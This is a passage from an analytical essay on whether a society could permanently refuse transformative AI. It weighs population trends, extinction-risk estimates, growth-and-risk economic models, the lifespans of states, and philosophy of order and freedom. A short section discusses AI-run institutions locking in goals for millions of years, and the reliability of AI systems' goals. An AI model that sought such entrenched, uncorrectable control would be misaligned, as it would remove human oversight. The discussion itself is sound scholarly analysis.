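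Arenberg and colleagues also show that birth rates are falling in groups that used to have large families. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 countries they examined and in all 16 groups they divided Indian women into. Among both religious and non-religious American women, those born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. This is strong evidence about large groups that mix with everyone else, but weaker evidence about the Amish, who keep themselves apart. Over several centuries, a single group whose birth rate stayed high would be enough to prove Hanson right.

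Jabberwocking's *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* attributes Amish fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is most of the explanation, a society that maintained its population the same way would probably fail the test of being acceptable to its members.

Neither path leads to a stationary population. If the population keeps shrinking, the society will have more and more old people and too few workers to look after them. Machines that could do the work would become more attractive, making it more likely that somebody breaks the refusal. If insular groups take over, most people will eventually descend from communities that care little for modern technology, which might strengthen the refusal. But growth of 3.4% a year cannot last. At that rate, the Amish would grow from 8 billion to 8 trillion in about 210 years, so they too would have to have smaller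 families or go hungry.

To keep the population steady, Russell proposed that a world authority give each nation a share of the world's food based on its population when the plan began, and no more if its numbers grew. He called this logical but "totally impracticable". It might restrain a fast-growing group, but it would do nothing for a country where people have too few children.

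## Is standing still safer than moving on?

A society could keep its population and economy steady and still die in a war or a plague. Refusing transformative AI would remove the danger that people build machines they cannot control, and would probably reduce some other dangers, since AI can help people design weapons. But the society would still face nuclear weapons, laboratories that can alter viruses, a damaged climate and asteroids. It would also lack any protection that transformative technology might have provided.

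Small risks to a society's survival add up over time, just as small risks to its refusal of transformative technology do. A society with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

### Natural dangers

Humans have never gone extinct, so we can't calculate a human extinction rate from past cases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimates which rates are compatible with how long humans have survived. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000, its chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Applying the same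 10% standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long record of survival behind them, even if most such species died early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that it changes their limits by less than a factor of two, unless science had almost no chance of appearing early. They think science did have some chance of appearing early, because a few communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

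These limits also fit the evidence on particular dangers. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years, by one estimate. That is more often than the limits allow for extinctions, but humans survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

The method covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites Seth Baum's warning that it ignores how natural shocks would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization, such as fertiliser factories and power grids, which early humans did not depend on. Modern astronomers, however, have used telescopes to trace the paths of about 95% of asteroids wider than 1 km, and they put the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000.

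### Dangers that people make

Human-made dangers have no comparable record, so estimates of them rely heavily on judgement. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates, including a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and some people would count a permanent halt as an example. He warns that he is aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

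In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, debated their forecasts and revised them. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's. "Extinction" here includes the population falling below 5,000.

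| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

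The forecasters estimated the total risk separately from the individual causes. The named causes other than AI add up to about 0.09%, but subtracting AI from the total leaves 0.62%, perhaps because the forecasters were allowing for causes that nobody had named. Subtracting AI from Ord's total leaves about 7%, mostly from engineered pandemics and from technologies not yet developed or foreseen. A society that stopped inventing would avoid some of that risk.

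The next table shows what each estimate would mean if the yearly risk stayed the same.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only (limit from the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | over 99% | 99% | 89% |
| Superforecasters, named causes except AI | 1 in 87,000 | 99% | 89% | 32% |
| Superforecasters, all causes except AI | 1 in 12,500 | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
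| Ord, all causes except AI | 1 in 1,300 | 46% | 0.05% | practically zero |

These careful estimates differ by a factor of more than sixty, and whether a society that stood still could last 10,000 years depends largely on which is closer to the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are any good at questions about 2100. Ord's figures may be too high, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the philosopher Thorstad has made this criticism of his estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics. But the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that the risk of extinction has at times been far above the natural rate. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, at those odds, if only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk that year was over four times their most cautious upper limit for the risk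 from natural causes.

A catastrophe that most people survive is much more likely than extinction. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) reports a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding such a war for 1,000 years would be about 9% at the experts' rate and 62% at the superforecasters'. Over 10,000 years, it would be less than 1% even at the superforecasters' rate.

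A society that keeps its nuclear weapons for that long should therefore expect to use them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly. They cite a study estimating that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocked the sunlight. Other modellers expect much less smoke. The survivors might rebuild, but they would have to keep refusing transformative technology while desperate for anything that would help.

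### The argument that stagnation is dangerous

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argues in *Securing posterity* (*Works in Progress*, 2021) that standing still is the riskier choice. In his introduction to the article, *The Risks of Stagnation*, he grants that faster growth could increase risk at first, but argues that a society that stopped growing would remain at its present level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroyed it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is. He points out that a world that had stopped at the technology of the 1920s would have had to keep burning fossil fuels because it had no clean way to replace them.

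*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the argument in mathematical form. In its simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. As with a permanent refusal, people have some chance of surviving forever only if the total hazard over all future years is finite. If technology stops advancing, the yearly hazard stays constant, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level. If they pass through a risky range of technology in 50 years instead of 100, they face about half the risk.

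This gives no reason to think that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, which makes the hazard rate

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning profitable but risky methods. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. In the paper's worked example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard and halving x divides it by four. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves and the hazard falls by half. Holding consumption steady as technology advances lowers the hazard in this way whenever β is greater than α.

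Richer people want to buy more safety because they give up less when they cut their spending and have more to lose. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, and a comfortable life is worth more to the person living it. The strength of this effect depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, under a planner's best policy, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only when γ is greater than 1. The hazard then eventually falls exponentially. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to give any chance of surviving forever, and when γ is below 1, it settles at a fixed level.

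They call this rise and fall in danger an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern some economists see in pollution as countries get richer. In their example, γ is 1.5, technology grows 2% a year, and the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2050. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead would add 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers to make the illustration clear, so the example is not a forecast.

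### How long the safety takes to arrive

If the world in this example stopped today, its hazard would stay at 0.1% instead of climbing to the peak. By a rough calculation from the same numbers, its total risk would stay below the growing world's for about three centuries. After 10,000 years it would almost certainly be gone, while the growing world would have about a 65% chance of surviving that long.

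In the example, growth makes society safer only slowly. The hazard falls by about 0.4% a year in the long run and would take some 700 years to reach a tenth of today's level. By then, technology would allow people to consume more than a million times as much as they do today, though they would choose to consume only a few hundred times as much and give up the rest for safety. A society that changed this much would not have stayed on a plateau.

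Modest progress would not be enough either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology that grows as a power of time rather than exponentially. With the numbers in their example, people have a chance of surviving forever only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. A society that allowed only steady, linear improvement would be as sure to perish eventually as one that allowed none.

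A society with a constant yearly risk of one in a billion is certain to end eventually, but it would probably last so long that nobody would call it unsafe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that when γ is below 1, civilization can't survive forever, but stopping at a low level of technology can give it a longer life expectancy than growing. For people who would be content with 10,000 or 100,000 years, the size of today's risk matters more than whether civilization must eventually end, and estimates of that risk are very uncertain.

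### If new discoveries are the danger

So far the hazard has come from technology that people already have, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Transition risk comes from developing something new, as in Bostrom's urn. To include it, they multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1 and policy does not change, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is above 1, going faster is more dangerous. Standing still reduces the hazard to zero, and they accept that complete stagnation is then the safest path.

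The real world has both kinds of risk. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, quotes the qualification that this rate can be finite, because going faster may make new experiments more dangerous. The commentary also tells executives that they can outrun risk, which the paper does not show.

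The same comparison applies to AI. Suppose AI would end every other danger once people had survived its arrival. Ord's figures give a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI and about a 1 in 1,300 chance each year from everything else, so a society that refused AI would accumulate an equal risk from the other causes in about 140 years. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. At their rates for other causes, the risk would take about 380 years to reach 3%, or about 2,600 years counting only the named causes. If AI would remove only half of the other dangers, all these periods double, and if it would remove none, refusing it is always safer.

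### Whether the risk will fall

Many people who think the present is very dangerous also think the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that civilizations which learn to limit their own powers pass safely through a "time of perils". In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that this belief has little support. The dangerous period would have to be short, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. The risk would then have to fall very low and stay there. Yet people who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and by that reasoning more powerful future technology should increase the danger.

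Sagan and Ord expect humanity to become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how it could become wise enough. If all countries united and cared about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens', preventing extinction would matter more to their governments. But many countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so it would matter at most twenty times more to those governments. He thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

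Thorstad takes the Kuznets argument more seriously, but he was criticising Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which consumption drove the risk. He objected that engineered diseases and AI come from advancing technology, however much people consume. In the newer model, technology itself raises the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection. It probably does, but he also argues that research into safety can create new dangers. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. He adds that governments tend to underspend on safety that benefits the whole world, because each would rather let the others pay.

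If money could not buy safety, the model's optimistic result would not hold. When β is no greater than α, people can keep the hazard low only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, and speeding up or slowing down makes no difference to whether they survive forever. A milder problem is that people could buy safety but don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the best possible policy, and they admit that a bad enough policy could reverse their result. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, one commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous weapons however rich people are. This seems right, since Americans are several times richer than they were in 1949 and their government still keeps thousands of nuclear warheads.

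Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for moving on, but it does not show that standing still is safe. If the risk stays at 20% per century, a society that stops has the same 11% chance of lasting 1,000 years as one that continues. Stopping helps only if new technology would raise the risk. He also leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by letting a single authority manage every other risk. A society that refuses transformative AI gives up that possibility.

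### Refusing some technologies and improving others

The case against stagnation applies most strongly to total relinquishment. In their main results, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up or slowing down all technology together, but they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model and an earlier one by Jones let inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. A society that selectively relinquished technology would be trying to make that choice permanently.

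The 2024 paper gives an example in which the best policy is to hold dangerous technology at its current level, though it uses the example to show when acceleration backfires. The example assumes that safety keeps improving even if dangerous technology does not advance. The hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology and starts at 1. If A never grows, the total hazard over all time is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−1), or 37%. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total is 2 and the chance falls to 14%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance is zero.

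Helpful and dangerous technologies probably can't be separated so neatly. The biology that produces vaccines also helps people make pathogens, and refusing advanced AI would slow safety research along with everything else. Refusing a technology can also push people towards something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power, which led to more coal use because demand for electricity kept growing. A society with a stationary economy would have less of this problem, but it would still have to replace whatever it refused.

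A society can become safer without inventing anything. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* replies that people can spend a larger share of their resources on safety without growing richer. Governments have already cut the world's nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, mainly by agreeing to dismantle them. A world that could enforce a refusal of AI everywhere would have inspectors and a way to settle disputes between great powers, and it could use both to cut the remaining arsenals and monitor dangerous laboratories. That could bring its yearly risk well below today's, but only as long as those institutions survived.

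## How long can a political order last?

Inspectors, courts and treaties can protect a society's refusal of transformative technology only while some political order maintains them, and most political orders in history have lasted a few centuries at most. A refusal could outlive the state that adopted it, but each new government would have to decide to keep it.

### The lifespan of states

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied premodern states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. In their main sample of 324 states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the average lifespan as about two centuries and reports the same pattern in a second database of 291 polities.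 An adult's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). As a result, hardly anyone lives much past 100, whereas a few states have lasted far longer than the rest.

These averages depend heavily on what counts as an ending. Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, gives different figures in his book *Goliath's Curse*, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, where the average state lasts 326 years and the largest ones average 155. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) follows historians' usual dates in its main database, so it counts Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another as endings. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the database, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence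 for more than 25 years. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or status were unclear. They include Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted about a thousand years, so the sample may be missing some of the most durable cases.

Even on the longer average, a state whose risk of ending stayed constant at 1 in 326 per year would have about a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1 in 20 trillion chance of lasting 10,000. The levelling-off in risk may also be partly an illusion, because if the frailest states fail first, the average risk among the survivors can stop rising even while each survivor keeps getting weaker.

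An institution can last much longer than a state. China selected officials by written examination for about 1,300 years, with interruptions, through several changes of dynasty. If governments last 200 years on average, a society's refusal of transformative technology would have to survive about 50 changes of government to last 10,000 years. For an even chance of surviving them all, it would need about a 98.6% chance of surviving each one.

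A world government would avoid conquest, which is a common way for states to end. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the history of farming states in the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states broke down from within, and neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but they all broke down from within and did not last especially long. In the model, states break down because population growth produces more would-be members of the elite than there are positions for them. A society with a stationary population might avoid that problem, so the result is more a warning that size does not ensure survival than a forecast that a world government would break down.

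### Inequality and complexity

Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that large hierarchies, which he calls Goliaths, cause their own failure. In his account, they arose where a few people could seize stored grain, monopolise the best weapons and rule over people who had nowhere else to go. Rulers then take more and more, rivals fight over the proceeds, and ordinary people become poorer and less willing to defend the state. Eventually a drought or invasion that the state could once have survived causes its collapse. According to Publishers Weekly, Kemp contrasts Goliaths with hunter-gatherer groups, which could split up and rejoin as conditions changed.

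If Kemp is right, a worldwide refusal has a built-in problem, because it must leave people nowhere to escape the rules. The remedy would be to keep wealth and power widely spread, as Russell wanted his world government to do. *The People's History of Collapse*, a review of Kemp's book, agrees with him that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. But a single explanation for five thousand years of collapses deserves some suspicion. Nearly all premodern states were very unequal, including the ones that lasted, so inequality alone can't explain why some fell sooner.

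The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave a different explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). His mechanism works in four steps:

1. A society solves a problem by adding something, such as an irrigation office, a standing army or a new tax.
2. People try the cheap and effective solutions first, so later additions cost more and achieve less.
3. The society still has to pay for all the earlier additions, which leaves it with little to spare in an emergency.
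4. Provinces and taxpayers get so little for their money that they would do as well on their own, and the next serious shock breaks the society into simpler pieces.

Suppose each new agency costs 1% of a society's output every year. The first prevents losses worth 8%, the second 4%, the third 2% and so on, halving each time. The fourth agency only breaks even. A society with sixteen agencies spends 16% of its output to prevent losses of 16%, so its members would be no worse off without them.

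Tainter's main example is Rome. Its early conquests paid for themselves, and after it seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC it stopped taxing its citizens in Italy. Once it had run out of rich neighbours to conquer, it had to fund the defence of its long frontiers from each year's harvest. Emperors put less and less silver in the coins, and by the late 260s the main "silver" coin was less than 5% silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, and some peasants abandoned their land.

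In Tainter's account, a society can postpone collapse by finding a new source of wealth, such as conquest or a better fuel. A world government would have nobody left to conquer, and a society that had given up invention could not develop a new fuel. Enforcing a ban on transformative technology would also add the kind of complexity he describes, because if forbidden AI keeps getting easier to build, inspections will cost more each decade without giving any more protection.

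This doesn't mean that such a society must collapse. The imaginary society above could stop at four agencies. Collapse requires a continuing supply of problems that need new solutions and a government that can't get rid of old ones, and a society with few new machines and a steady population would probably meet fewer new problems than ours does. Tainter later described the Byzantine Empire as an exception. It lost its richest provinces to Arab armies in the seventh century, simplified its administration, supported many of its soldiers with land instead of full pay, and survived for about another 800 years. Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says in a University of Exeter news release that some societies came through their crises and lived much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. Refusing transformative technology doesn't prevent a society from reinventing itself, provided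 that it keeps that one rule each time.

Tainter also argued that strong neighbours take over a weakened state before it can collapse. A world government has no neighbours, so if it failed, it would collapse everywhere at once. The survivors would not build advanced AI for a long time, but the inspectors would be gone, and the people who rebuilt would not have promised to avoid the technology.

### Handing an order on

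Even a political order that nobody attacks has to pass from people who die to people who were not there at the start, most visibly when the next ruler is chosen. The history blog ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) compares kings with the tyrants who seized power in Greek cities. Both ruled alone, but they had very different records of succession. A king's subjects had customs that told them whom to obey next, while a tyrant's authority was largely personal. Aristotle wrote that the longest-lived tyranny, at Sicyon, lasted a hundred years.

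Everyone else is replaced more slowly, and the process is harder to control. Later generations will not have felt the founders' fears, and values can also shift within a lifetime. Gallup found that American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, partly because young people replaced old ones and partly because people changed their minds.

Even people who want to preserve a rule exactly will make mistakes. If each generation passed on 99% of what it received, and nobody corrected the losses, only 3.5% would remain after 10,000 years. Writing preserves the words much better than this, but not their meaning. English speakers now need a translation to read the laws that King Alfred issued in English in the ninth century. A ban on "artificial intelligence" written in 2026 would need interpreters long before 10,000 years had passed, and they could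 gradually change it.

### Dictatorships and their heirs

Dictators have tried harder than anyone to stop this drift. "The Totalitarian Threat", economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, examines their record (extracts in Econlib 2005). Nazi Germany lasted about twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky.

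Bryan Caplan thinks luck had a lot to do with the end of totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. Germany lost a war it might have avoided. In the other two countries, power passed to new leaders who believed in the system less than the old ones had. He argues in Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation lost power because it would not kill on Stalin's scale to keep it. Economic failure and nationalism in the Soviet republics surely mattered too. But North Korea fits his view fairly well, since the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice despite terrible poverty.

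Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian regimes. They need successors who still believe in the system, but to keep up with freer and richer rivals, they have to let some of those successors learn about the outside world, which weakens their belief. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its officials would have no better-run country to visit. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more.

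*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, stresses that to become stable, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A worldwide refusal of transformative technology would reduce outside competition. No country could pull ahead by inventing such technology, so a government that ruled badly would have less reason to reform. A democratic world order could transfer power more peacefully, but each generation would have regular chances to vote to end the refusal.

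### Lock-in by AI

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of decay. They claim that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They do not predict that this will happen.

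Part of the method is ordinary error correction. Suppose a text exists in nine digital copies, and a given bit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in each copy between checks. If a computer resets every bit to the majority version at each check, the bit is lost only when at least five copies are wrong, which happens about once in 80 million checks. Adding copies makes the loss rarer, and storing them far apart keeps a local disaster from destroying them all.

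Digital storage can already preserve a constitution's wording, but not the human judges who interpret it. An AI system's mind is also digital, so an institution could keep the AI systems that first interpreted its constitution, check later versions against them, and run an unaltered copy whenever a new case raised doubts about what the founders meant. Police and soldiers could be AI systems with the same goals, which would leave no disloyal army to stage a coup. These systems would not grow old, so there would be no succession.

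The scheme depends on AI systems that reliably have the goals their makers intend, and nobody can yet guarantee that. Karnofsky had relied on a similar claim in his writing about this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the weakest parts of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The later paper is much more careful, and its central argument about copying is hard to dispute, although an institution could still fail through a flaw that all its copies shared.

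AI of this kind would govern the world, so it would be transformative under any of the definitions considered earlier. It is the strongest known means of making a refusal permanent, but it is also the main thing the society refuses. The society could build one such system to forbid all the others, but that would fail the test of consistency. If it builds none, it can still keep the nine copies of the text, but it has to rely on mortal people to read them.

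### What has lasted without it

Some traditions have survived for thousands of years without machines to preserve them. Brahmin reciters in India have passed on the Rigveda for roughly 3,000 years, mostly from memory. Students learned the verses in several different word orders, so that a mistake in one would show up when compared with the others. The Catholic Church has replaced its leader more than 250 times, usually with an elderly man who has no legitimate heirs. Icelanders can read sagas from 800 years ago with little more than modernised spelling.

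Hunter-gatherers lived in small groups without states for far longer than any state has lasted. Kemp argues that for about 200,000 years these groups were fluid and egalitarian, and stopped anyone from ruling permanently. But archaeologists can't observe much of the politics of that period, and some later hunter-gatherers had chiefs and slaves, so it is doubtful that all the groups were like this.

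These cases show that some of what people hand down can outlast states. They are weaker evidence about how long a society can refuse a technology. Hunter-gatherers did not know how to build factories, so they were not refusing them, and most lost their land once farmers and states wanted it. The sound of the Vedic hymns survived better than their meaning. Yaska, who wrote about Vedic words more than 2,000 years ago, already had to answer a scholar who thought the hymns meant nothing.

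A religious tradition can also split and lose whole branches without losing a rule, as long as one branch keeps it, whereas a refusal of transformative technology lasts only if every branch keeps it. Jewish law has forbidden pork for well over 2,000 years, even though countless people have broken the ban. Suppose a tradition has 20 independent branches, each with an even chance of keeping a certain rule for 1,000 years. The rule has about a 99.9999% chance of surviving in at least one branch, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving in all 20.

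## Does freedom depend on order?

A society that needed every part of the world to keep refusing transformative technology would have strong reasons to put order first. Order here means that people can rely on physical safety, settled rules and the enforcement of agreements. Many political thinkers have held that freedom depends on it. If they are right, strict enforcement might cost people less freedom than it seems to. But people use the slogan "order before freedom" for three different claims:

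- The conceptual claim is that secure rules are part of what freedom is.
- The causal claim is that freedom does not last without order.
- The priority claim is that order should win when the two conflict.

Someone can accept the conceptual and causal claims and still reject the priority claim. Even if secure rules are part of freedom, so is free speech, and a government that abolishes free speech to make the rules slightly more secure may leave people less free overall. And even if freedom can't exist without order, it may need only a certain amount of it. A pianist can't play without eating, but that is no reason for her to eat whenever she could be playing.

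A rough calculation shows when the causal claim justifies a sacrifice. Suppose a free society has a 1% chance each year of losing its freedom, so its freedom lasts 100 years on average. A measure that takes away 5% of people's freedom and cuts the risk to 0.1% gives them the equivalent of 950 years of full freedom, so anyone who cares about freedom should probably accept it. But if the risk is already 0.1%, a measure that takes away 20% of their freedom and cuts the risk to 0.09% gives them the equivalent of about 889 years, compared with 1,000 without it. Nobody can really measure freedom in percentages, but the example shows that a concern for lasting freedom can support one sacrifice and count against another, while the priority claim supports both.

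### Hobbes and Locke on absolute power

The best-known argument for putting order first comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) was published at the end of the English civil wars. Hobbes asked how people would live if there were no common power that they all feared. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help, so nobody is safe. Two people who want the same field become enemies. A farmer who would gladly leave his neighbour alone can't be sure that the neighbour would do the same, so his safest course may be to attack first. Hobbes thought that people fight out of this distrust, as well as for gain and for reputation.

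Hobbes used "war" to mean any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, even if no fighting is under way. Nobody farms or builds then, because somebody else may take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Promises don't help if nobody enforces them, so Hobbes argued that people should agree with one another to give all their power to one ruler or assembly. He reminded readers who doubted his view of human nature that they locked their chests at home even though they had laws and armed officers to protect them.

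This is mainly an argument for the priority claim, since Hobbes accepted that people naturally love liberty and thought they should give up most of it for safety. It is persuasive about the need for some government, but much less so about the need for an absolute one. Hobbes conceded that kings live in a state of war with each other, and that this does not cause the same misery because each king protects his subjects' work. By his own account, then, people can live tolerably with no power above their rulers. That weakens the use of his argument to support a world government, although nuclear weapons have made war between states far more dangerous than it was in 1651.

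Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), agreed that life without government is insecure, because it lacks a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a sentence. He argued that people who judge their own cases favour themselves and punish their enemies too harshly. But absolute monarchs "are but men", and they judge their own cases in every dispute with a subject. Locke compared people who accept such a ruler to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to let lions eat them. He thought it worse to face one man who commands 100,000 others than to face 100,000 separate men.

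Locke also gave the conceptual claim its classic form. He wrote that the purpose of law is "to preserve and enlarge freedom". Liberty, for Locke, means being free from other people's violence and restraint, which is impossible where anyone stronger can do as he likes. He added that a law hardly confines people if it only keeps them away from bogs and precipices. But he meant law that rulers publish, apply equally to rich and poor, and use for the public good. A decree that a ruler can change overnight does not enlarge freedom in this sense, even if it keeps the peace. Locke therefore condemns order that rests on arbitrary power, so his version of the conceptual claim counts against the priority claim.

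Hobbes thought that divided power leads to quarrels about who decides, and then to civil war. This does happen, but many countries have divided power among parliaments, courts and ministers for generations without a civil war. Locke's objection also applies to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom described. Such surveillance might protect people from a neighbour building a forbidden machine, but nothing would protect them from the people running the surveillance unless courts or voters could stop them.

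### Burke and Huntington on what must come first

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke refused to congratulate the French on their liberty until he knew how they had combined it with government, an obedient army, a working tax system, secure property, religion, and peace and order. He was making the causal claim, that without these things liberty does people no good while they have it and probably won't last. He had come closer to the conceptual claim in 1774, when as a candidate for Parliament he told the voters of Bristol that the only liberty he meant was "a liberty connected with order", which could not exist without order and virtue.

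Events in France seemed to prove him right. The revolutionary government executed the king and thousands of citizens, and Napoleon seized power in 1799. A lack of order is one explanation. *Generating freedom* (Tijsterman, 2024) describes another, from an 1819 lecture in which the French writer Benjamin Constant blamed a mistaken idea of freedom. Constant thought the revolutionaries had tried to revive the freedom of ancient city-states, where citizens ruled together but had no rights against the community. He argued that this led the revolutionaries to treat dissenters as traitors. On this account, people died because the government had too much power over individuals. Both explanations may be partly true, since the government was fighting foreign armies and revolts at home, and it used these dangers to justify the executions.

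Liberty Fund's *Burke and the French Revolution IV* explains that Burke located liberty in the actual practices of a people's assemblies, courts, churches and businesses. Order, for him, did not consist mainly of force. He distrusted institutions that reformers design all at once from a theory. A new world authority to prevent transformative technology would be such an institution, so Burke's argument offers little support for creating one.

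The American political scientist Samuel Huntington turned the causal claim into a theory of development. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many American scholars expected economic growth, education and democracy to advance together in newly independent countries. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, argued that these good things often work against each other:

1. Growth, schooling and the move to cities bring new groups into politics with new demands.
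2. Parties, courts and civil services develop more slowly.
3. When demands outrun institutions, frustrated groups turn to riots, revolts and coups.
4. Governments should therefore build order before they widen participation, and early elections can do harm.

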